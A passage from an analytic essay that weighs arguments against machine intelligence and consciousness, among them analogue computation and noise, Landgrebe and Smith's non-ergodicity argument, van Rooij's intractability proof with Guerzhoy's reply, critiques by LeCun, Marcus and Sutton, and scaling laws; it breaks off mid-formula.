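x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i )

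Here the x's are the neurons' values, the u's are the external inputs, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ turns any total below 0 into 0 and any total above 1 into 1, and leaves totals in between unchanged.

Such networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute if all their weights are rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers). Allowing real-valued weights lets them do more, and a single irrational weight is enough. Given time that grows exponentially with the length of the question, they can then answer every yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including those no Turing machine can settle.

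The extra power comes from the endless digits of a real number, which can store an endless table of answers. Siegelmann and Sontag used one weight to encode a family of circuits, one for each length of input. In a simpler example, all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and w is the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs for ever. A device that holds w can read its digits in turn by repeatedly doubling it and removing the whole-number part. No Turing machine can compute w, so the device holds a table of answers that no program could produce.

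Someone, or some lucky accident of nature, would have to set w correctly for such a device to work. The setting would also have to be extremely precise, because every doubling of w doubles any error in it. To read the hundredth digit, the device must hold w to within about 2^-100, or 8 × 10^-31. If one volt represented the number 1, a disturbance of a millionth of a trillionth of a trillionth of a volt could spoil the answer.

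Siegelmann and Sontag argued that a physical constant can affect a system even if nobody can measure it exactly. For instance, the motion of a mass on a spring depends on the spring's true stiffness. They also claimed that their networks are weakly robust, since small enough changes do not affect a computation, though the changes have to be smaller for longer computations. They accepted that rational constants would give the spring the same qualitative behaviour over any finite stretch of time, which would include a human life.

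Real devices also pick up new noise at every step. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that arbitrarily small amounts of such noise reduce analogue models to the power of finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no tape to write on, so it cannot check whether brackets match in expressions of unlimited length. Sontag, who also helped prove the extra power of perfect networks, worked with Maass on noise that follows a bell curve, in which large errors are rare but always possible. They showed that a network with this noise cannot reliably tell whether a long string began with a 0, because the noise gradually erases the trace of the first symbol.

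These proofs remove the advantage that infinite precision seemed to give an analogue brain. They do not make brains inferior to laptops, because a laptop has limited memory and so, strictly speaking, is also a finite automaton.

Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy communication channel shows how little information a continuous signal may carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the greatest number of bits per second that the channel can carry reliably, B is the range of frequencies it passes, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The formula assumes noise that follows a bell curve and is equally strong at all frequencies. For a range of 1 kilohertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100:

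C = 1,000 × log₂(101) ≈ 1,000 × 6.66 ≈ 6,700 bits per second

Two thousand measurements a second fully describe such a signal, so each measurement carries about 3.3 bits, as if the signal had only ten distinguishable levels. Cutting the noise power by a factor of 10,000 would only triple the capacity, to about 20,000 bits per second. The capacity becomes infinite only if the noise disappears.

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a neuron. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons had a channel like this one, together they would carry about 6 × 10^14 bits per second. That is a lot of data, and a computer would also have to work out what the neurons do with it, but the difficulty is the amount of computing required.

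Some analogue process in the brain might still compute something no digital machine can approximate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, cites a proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that some differential equations have solutions no digital machine can compute. The survey adds that whether brains use such processes remains to be seen. Noise is a strong reason to doubt that they do. If they do, engineers could still try to build AI from analogue hardware.

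### The argument from the brain's storage capacity

Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, claims to prove that conscious experience needs more information than the brain could store digitally. The argument begins with a "stimulus frame", everything a person can consciously distinguish through the senses at one instant. Knight estimates its size as follows:

| Sense | Bits per frame |
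|---|---|
| Sight | 25,000 |
| Hearing | 320 |
| Smell | 40 |
| Taste | 40 |
| Touch | 150,000 |

The total is 175,400 bits, which Knight rounds up to 200,000. At 15 frames a second, a 100-year life would contain about 47.3 billion frames, or 9.46 × 10^15 bits. Knight estimates the brain's capacity at 2.8 × 10^15 bits by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse. The requirement is about 3.4 times this capacity.

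Knight adds up all the frames because experience depends on history. A sip of red wine surprises someone who was just drinking white, but not someone who was already drinking red. Knight concludes from this that specifying a conscious state requires every earlier frame, whether or not the person remembers it.

That conclusion is mistaken, because a state can depend on its whole history without containing a record of it. The information needed to specify a state depends on how many states are possible, not on how many histories could have led to them. Whether a lamp is on depends on every press of its switch since it was installed, yet one bit is enough to specify its state. Likewise, the surprised drinker needs to retain only that the last sip was white wine.

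The result is also sensitive to how touch is counted. Knight reduces the figures for sight and hearing to allow for compression, then divides each by ten to allow for other limits of perception, but makes neither reduction for touch, although neighbouring patches of skin often feel much the same thing. Dividing touch by ten as well brings a frame down to about 40,000 bits and the lifetime total to about 1.9 × 10^15, which fits within Knight's estimate of the brain's capacity. Even with the original figures, a person would not fill the available storage until the age of about 30, so the argument gives no reason to deny that a younger person's brain is a digital computer.

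A real shortage of storage would not count in favour of an analogue brain either, because the figure of 4.7 bits per synapse already estimates how much a graded biological connection can hold. Quantum storage would not obviously help, since reading out n qubits yields at most n bits. And even if every step of the argument were correct, engineers could give a computer more memory than a brain. The 9.46 × 10^15 bits that Knight asks for would fit on about sixty 20-terabyte hard drives.

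### Why living matter might be needed for consciousness

Knight's paper, like most arguments that minds require living matter, is about consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as the feeling of a scraped knee or the taste of chocolate. Many philosophers and scientists think the right kind of computation is enough to produce consciousness, a view called computational functionalism. The philosopher John Searle proposed an alternative called biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness is a biological process caused by the brain, much as digestion is caused by the stomach. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version that ties consciousness to being alive.

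In Searle's most famous thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering written questions in Chinese. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese. Campero and colleagues also ask whether the argument applies only to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules or to neural networks as well. In either case, the thought experiment assumes that the room gives excellent answers.

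A different argument starts from the idea that what a system computes depends on how an observer interprets it, an idea Campero and colleagues trace to Searle and Hilary Putnam. Suppose a circuit outputs five volts when both its inputs are five volts, and zero otherwise. If five volts means "true", the circuit computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If zero volts means "true", the same circuit computes OR. Nothing in the circuit determines which one it computes. But whether someone is in pain does not depend on how an observer labels their brain. So, the argument goes, computation cannot be what makes a brain conscious.

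David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini reply that physical facts do constrain which computations a system performs. A device that multiplies must give the right product for every pair of numbers someone might enter, which rules out a rock whose atoms happen to match one calculation. This argument answers the rock example better than the AND/OR circuit, where both readings work for every input. The ambiguity is harmless in practice, since relabelling the voltages in an autopilot does not change where the aircraft goes.

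Other critics point to the close link between life and computation in the brain. Engineers design computers so that software can ignore the details of the hardware. In a neuron, chemical processes affect the electrical signals, which in turn affect the chemistry, so there may be no clear boundary between a mental program and the tissue that runs it. Unlike chips, living cells also maintain and rebuild themselves. The obvious reply to the first point is to simulate more biological detail. As Campero and colleagues observe, some of these criticisms may restrict only which algorithms could produce consciousness. The second point is harder to answer by adding detail, since a simulated cell does not really keep itself alive. But those who make this point still have to explain why self-maintenance should produce experience.

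Biological naturalists tend to regard carbon as a better building material than silicon because it forms stronger bonds and its waste products are gases. Few claim that it has a special essence. A silicon copy of a person that breathed oxygen would produce silicon dioxide, the solid that makes up most sand, instead of carbon dioxide.

### Whether any useful ability requires consciousness

A limit on consciousness would stall AI only if some ability that people value depends on consciousness. Most of these arguments do not address whether one does. In Campero and colleagues' classification of 14 objections to digital consciousness, only three concern the outputs a system can produce from its inputs. The other eleven concern how the system produces its outputs or what it is made of.

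Some supporters of integrated information theory are among the firmest opponents of digital consciousness, but the theory places no limit in principle on what digital machines can do. It measures consciousness by Φ, which depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Φ is zero for any feed-forward system, in which signals travel in one direction without loops. Since a feed-forward system can implement any input-output function, an unconscious system could in theory reproduce any behaviour. Campero and colleagues reproduce a small example in which three circuits all count eight signals and then fire. One has a high Φ, one has a lower Φ, and one splits into parts and has a Φ of zero. The theory is controversial, and a feed-forward copy of a complicated system with loops might need an impractical number of components.

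Penrose takes the opposite view, that genuine understanding requires awareness, and he expected questioning to expose machines that lacked it. Dreyfus also treated a form of consciousness as necessary for intelligence when he put "fringe consciousness" on his list. But he described it by its function, which is to let information at the edge of attention guide a person's thinking. A machine could perform that function without feeling anything, unless someone shows that the feeling itself contributes something, which Dreyfus did not try to do.

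Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that machines would need a new computing paradigm to replicate people, because neurons do more complicated things than transistors and mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of present computers. This claim concerns ability and is separate from the question of experience. The point about theorems faces the same difficulties as Lucas's and Penrose's arguments. As for neurons, a computer can use thousands or millions of transistors to imitate each one, so the question is how much computing power that would take.

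Some people hope to survive death by having their minds copied into a computer. Campero and colleagues note that this would fail if consciousness needs analogue processing that digital machines lack. This is the one service for which customers would be buying consciousness itself, so they would have good reason to care whether the copy was conscious even if it behaved perfectly. Companies that buy AI to write software or answer customers' questions would not have that reason to care whether it is conscious.

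## The view that intelligence cannot be modelled or learned by a machine

Some critics accept that the brain is ordinary physical matter but still conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is out of reach. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that nobody can build a good enough mathematical model of intelligence. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour from examples would take an impossible amount of computing.

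### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claimed that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They restate and defend the claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
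2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that one history of the system can differ lastingly from the average over all its possible histories.
3. Examples from the past of such a system therefore do not represent the situations that come later.
4. Machine learning has only past examples to work from, and mathematicians cannot write down the equations of a complex system directly.
5. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate model of intelligence, and a computer can only run models that somebody has obtained.

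Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists their seven marks of a complex system in his 2023 *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The system's parts and boundaries change over time, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. Several physical forces act at once. Averages over the system's possible states do not predict its path, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and its interface with its surroundings keeps shifting. Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market are standard examples of complex systems.

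A faster computer would not help, because the argument is about whether the models are available. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That sounds like a barrier of method, though a formidable one. In 2026 he and Landgrebe went further, saying they do not think the human mind can create such mathematics, but they offer this as a judgement, without proof.

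### Non-ergodic processes

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. Rolling a fair die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 6,000 times and 6,000 people who each roll it once will both average about 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth over many players is:

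½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

So average wealth rises by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds and lose the other half, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The growth per round for that player is:

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

The typical player therefore loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the two figures soon move apart:

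| Rounds | Average over all players | Typical player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

The gamble shows that an average can mislead, but not that a non-ergodic process is impossible to learn. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can estimate the two multipliers and their probabilities, and then predict both columns of the table. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple and say that its regularity does not carry over to real complex systems. If they are right, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems unlearnable.

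A non-ergodic process can still be predictable. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and then writes down that result every day forever. This process is non-ergodic because heads make up half the results across all possible histories, but any single history is all heads or all tails. Yet one day's observation is enough to predict the rest.

### From training data to new situations

The third step of the argument carries most of the weight. In supervised learning, a training program adjusts a model f to reduce its average error on n known examples:

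R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an input, y_i is the right output, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from y_i. Users care about the true risk, R(f), the average error over the cases the model will be used on. With enough examples, R̂ is a good estimate of R, provided that the examples and the cases in use come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common in one as in the other.

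A bank might train a fraud detector on last year's payments and find that it misjudges 1% of them. If criminals invent a new trick this year, the bank can no longer use that figure to predict how well the detector will do. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are always changing in this way, so a model in use will always face cases its training data did not cover. On their view, good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

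A model can work without a guarantee that it will. The new fraud may still involve large transfers to recently opened accounts, and a detector that learned this pattern will catch it. How well a model works after a change depends on what the old and new situations have in common, and the argument does not show that they share too little.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines tested on continually renewed data will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or part of a word). Taken literally, this is hard to believe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 twenty-word sequences, so almost any long conversation contains sequences that were in no training set, and chatbots routinely handle them. The prediction is more plausible if it refers to wholly new kinds of situations, but then only experiments can settle it. Landgrebe and Smith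 dispute the benchmark scores that others cite as evidence of general ability, but concede that faulty tests would not prove AGI impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, so no program can emulate it, and that AGI would require such a program. They now describe LLMs as partial models that produce mostly correct syntax. An anonymous reviewer of their book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) thought that LLMs had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning, and found the book much less convincing than Landgrebe and Smith would like.

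### The universal approximation theorem

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that neural networks can represent almost anything. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published proofs of this in 1989. The result covers networks with one layer of hidden neurons between input and output:

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

The input x is a list of numbers, A and C are tables of weights, and b is a list of offsets. The network applies a fixed function σ to each hidden neuron's total. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any margin of error above zero, some network of this form matches the function to within that margin everywhere in the region.

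For example, if σ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, the graph of the network's output is made of straight segments, and each hidden neuron can add one bend. With ten neurons, the network can follow the curve x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025. With a hundred, the error falls to 0.000025.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can therefore represent it. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

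- The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a limited set of examples will find them.
- It applies only within a bounded region, whereas complex systems keep moving into new territory. The ten-neuron network above illustrates the problem. At x = 3, far outside the region, it gives 4.8 when the right answer is 9.
- It assumes a fixed function to approximate, and a complex system may not provide one.

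The first answer is correct, and it shows that the theorem alone does not imply AGI. The third is weaker. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time, but a single function can give the right answer each time if its input includes the day's news. In any case, a theorem about what networks can represent is no reason to think that training will fail.

### Simulating the brain from physics

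Another reply is that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can in principle simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody has that information or could measure it. Unlike Penrose, they do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable even with the right model.

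This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. Their last answer is less convincing. They say even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But people cannot predict an open environment either, and an exact simulation of a competent engineer would be as good at engineering as the original.

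### Whether AGI needs a model of a brain

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures the actual weather only in part. Simon's review uses a similar comparison against them. Nobody can forecast to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, living on as a computer program may require a copy of a particular brain, but AGI requires only a system with human-level intelligence, which need not match any existing person or be as complex as one.

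The book's own definition of an adequate model supports this objection. Simon (2024) reports in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that a model counts as adequate if it meets a given set of requirements, even if it departs from reality in ways that do not affect them. By that standard, a program that does a job well is adequate for that job, whether or not it resembles a brain.

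Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, because disturbing only part of the brain's activity, as intoxication does, harms thinking. This shows that a brain depends on its parts, but a machine with a different design may not need the same ones, just as an electric car runs without the fuel pump that a petrol car needs.

They could fall back on the claim that a machine must at least be a complex system. Simon sees no clear reason why a computer could not run one. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell in a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours, and the patterns can become very complicated. Training a neural network also has several of the book's seven features of complex systems. For example, the network's parameters keep changing, and training is non-ergodic because it can get stuck in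 one region of possible settings.

Simon also suspects that approximations can sometimes be accurate enough. NASA has changed the path of one asteroid and brought back samples from another, even though the equations for several bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution. Planetary motion is much simpler than a brain, as he acknowledges, so this is evidence only against the sweeping claim that systems without exact solutions cannot be predicted.

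### Whether people could learn either

People also learn from limited experience and then face new situations. If this limitation rules out machine intelligence, it seems to rule out human intelligence too.

Landgrebe and Smith say that people cope with complex surroundings, and Simon asks what coping means. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the weather or the stock market, then people do not cope, since hurricanes surprise them and few investors reliably beat the market. If it means something less, then rough approximations are good enough, and computers can use those too. Computer models of hurricanes are imperfect, but they are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

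In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which they say the human brain can do. But evolution shaped the brain over many generations, and each person then spends years learning. If this past preparation helps people with new situations, old and new situations must have something in common, and a machine might also learn what they have in common.

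Strict materialists who hold this view can reply that the brain does not work by building mathematical models. They would still need to explain, in purely physical terms, what it does instead and why no machine could do the same.

Their view does not imply that an AI winter is coming. According to Astral Codex Ten, the book predicts that narrow AI, which does particular tasks, will enhance technology "to an enormous extent". In 2026 they described LLMs as very effective for writing software if people review the output carefully. If they are right, investors who paid specifically for AGI will be disappointed, but those who paid for useful tools may not be.

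### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that finding one by machine learning takes an infeasible amount of time and data.

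They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, b. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and the string for a situation has length n, so a larger n allows more complicated situations. For each situation, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

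Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success also shrinks no faster than that.

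The other conditions also make the task easier. The data contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real problem must be at least as hard as this idealised one.

They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If the time grows as n³, doubling n from 50 to 100 makes the work take eight times as long. If it grows as 2^n, the same change makes it take about 10^15 times as long. Their proof places Dr. Ingenia's task among the NP-hard problems. Most computer scientists believe that these problems have no fast solutions, but nobody has proved it.

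The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human thought. A solver receives samples that each pair a string of n digits with a single 0 or 1. It must decide whether some short, fast program always predicts the 0 or 1 correctly from the string, or whether no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver is promised that one of these is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

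Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the puzzle's samples as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh samples. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance, at least once in enough attempts. If none exists, every program it finds will fail the test. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

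Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look human-like but will prove very different under rigorous testing. They extend this to broad abilities such as language and reasoning, and say that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because combining the pieces would also be intractable.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes meaning. It first stands for human behaviour, but in the proof itself it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on the puzzle's data, so it could exist without solving the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction.

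If Dr. Ingenia's method has to work for every such distribution, the proof is valid. But it then shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because nothing in the mathematics refers to people. Yet neural networks have learned to classify those pictures. The proof would also apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is easy.

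Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Photographs also have structure, unlike random dots. A learning method can have built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, that suit the structure of its data. Convolutional networks learn especially well from photographs because they detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. No one knows whether any method has the right biases for human behaviour in general, but the proof does not rule it out.

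The result also does not establish a minimum difficulty for the real task. Dr. Ingenia's problem assumes perfect data, which makes it easier than the real task, but it requires handling any distribution, which may make it much harder.

One way to repair the argument is to say that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as the puzzle. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the training data include their written steps. Without those steps it may be impossible, but for the uninteresting reason that the data lack necessary information. Nobody could learn to predict messages encoded with a secret random key that is missing from the data, and an AI system does not need that ability to match a person.

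### Worst cases and actual cases

The worst-case proof by van Rooij and colleagues shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. It leaves open whether all such methods fail on human behaviour.

Guerzhoy compares this with a problem called SAT, which is to decide whether a formula built from true-or-false statements can be made true by some choice of truth values. With 100 statements there are about 10^30 choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. But a computer can quickly solve a formula that is a list of conditions involving only two statements each, even with thousands of statements. For example, if the conditions include "A or B" and "not A or C", then B must be true if A is false, and C must be true if A is true. The computer can follow chains of such steps quickly. A proof that SAT is hard in general therefore does not show that a particular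 formula is hard.

The same caution applies to Turing's result about deciding whether programs stop, since it is easy to tell that a program that only prints one word will stop. Landgrebe and Smith's argument has a similar gap, although it is not a proof about worst cases. A complex system can be unpredictable in detail and still have regularities that are good enough for a particular job.

Children provide some evidence that human behaviour is not a worst case. They learn to talk and to get on with other people from a limited number of examples. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's brain is running a learning method that works on this kind of data in a practical amount of time. That method's starting point came from evolution, and engineers may find it hard to match. The theorem does not measure how hard, because it describes how difficulty grows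 as situations become more complicated and gives no figure for situations as complicated as those people face.

Nobody has the precise mathematical description of human behaviour that would be needed to show that it is hard to learn, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is easy.

Worst-case results have discouraged AI researchers before. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) links the first AI winter to slow progress in the 1970s on programs that search for mathematical proofs, at a time when researchers were discovering how many problems are NP-hard. The paper argues that the difficulty of the general problem accurately measures how hard it is to discover proofs. But the general problem covers every statement anyone could write down, while mathematicians choose which statements to work on, often ones that resemble theorems they have already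 proved.

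## The view that today's methods will stall

Some prominent critics of today's AI accept that a machine could match a person but expect current methods to stall. They think LLMs lack something that intelligence requires, or that the data, chips, power and money needed for each new generation will run short.

Many researchers share part of this view. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Respondents could have given this answer whether they expected one new idea to lead to AGI within a year or expected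 no AGI this century, so the figure is not a forecast of a stall.

### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. He argues that most of what people know about the physical world is missing from the text that LLMs learn from.

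In talks in 2025 he compared the data in a large text collection with what a small child sees. Thirty trillion tokens of text take up roughly 10^14 bytes, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow through the optic nerves at about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

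So the child has taken in as much data in four years as the LLM gets from the text. But one moment of vision looks much like the next, so most of those bytes carry little new information. LeCun replies that this redundancy lets a system learn to predict. Children born blind are a harder case for him, because they learn to talk and reason without this data.

LeCun's alternative is to train networks on video to predict a compressed description of the scene instead of every pixel. The description can omit details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A network that tries to predict those details will produce a blurred average of the possibilities. In 2025 his team at Meta trained one such system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. To move an object, the system predicts the results of many possible actions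 and picks the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that world models can work for simple handling tasks, but it doesn't show whether LLMs will fail at anything in particular.

LeCun has also argued that LLMs go wrong because they produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability:

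P = (1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. The formula holds only if an answer can never recover from a bad token. Newer "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, often break that condition because they go back over their work when they detect a mistake.

### Marcus on reliability

The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples but become unreliable further away. He thinks scaling covers more cases but does not change how networks generalise. This resembles Landgrebe and Smith's argument about new situations, except that Marcus thinks other methods could solve the problem.

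In June 2025 Marcus discussed *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Apple researchers that tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The models solved small versions and failed almost completely on large ones, even when the researchers gave them the procedure, which an ordinary program of a few lines can follow without error. Marcus concluded that nobody can trust an LLM to carry out a procedure reliably.

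Other researchers objected that some of the puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write, and that one set of river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete all 1,023 moves of the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time, so failing it doesn't show that the model has misunderstood the rules. But the reason for the failure may not matter much to a customer who needs the whole job done correctly.

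Marcus can point to newer evidence that AI's abilities are uneven. A leading model that outperforms people on some science questions reads analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

Marcus recommends combining neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols. Companies already do some of this when they let an LLM write and run code. An LLM that writes a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, for example, doesn't need to work out the moves itself. If Marcus is right about the weakness, it is a limit of the current method, and engineers have started to work around it.

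### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that LLMs learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An LLM that predicts the next word has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens there can correct it. It also stops learning when its training ends, whereas a new employee keeps learning on the job.

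Sutton and David Silver, who led AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, set out an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect systems that learn only from human data to run short of useful data and to struggle to go beyond what people already know. One of their examples of the alternative is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated some 100 million more by trying to prove statements and having a computer check the results.

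Proofs suit this method unusually well because a computer can check them quickly and with certainty. A company that tries a business plan may wait years to learn whether it worked, and even then may not know which decision was responsible. Sutton's argument is therefore more convincing about where new data could come from than about whether systems can learn every job this way.

### Diminishing returns

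LLMs improve regularly with scale, but each further improvement takes a larger increase in scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured this using loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1 to about 37%.

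They found that loss L falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

To halve the loss, computation must therefore grow by a factor of:

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

| Increase in computation | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 10,000 times | 63% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

Each tenfold increase removes about 11% of whatever loss remains, at ten times the computation of the step before.

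Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years.

Nobody has a formula that converts loss into usefulness. On this curve, the 10,000-fold increase since 2020 would have reduced loss by only 37%, yet in that time language models went from writing passable paragraphs to writing working software. A small drop in loss can come from a model learning something that matters a lot, such as how to carry a digit in a sum.

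### What later work revised

The factor of a million is approximate because the exponent is uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated the exponent from their other measurements and got 0.054, which lowers the factor to about 375,000.

A bigger correction concerns the lowest loss that any model could reach. Text is partly unpredictable, since no reader can know what name a novelist will give the next character. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of the theory of deep learning, therefore uses a formula with a floor:

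L(C) = L_∞ + A × C^(−α)

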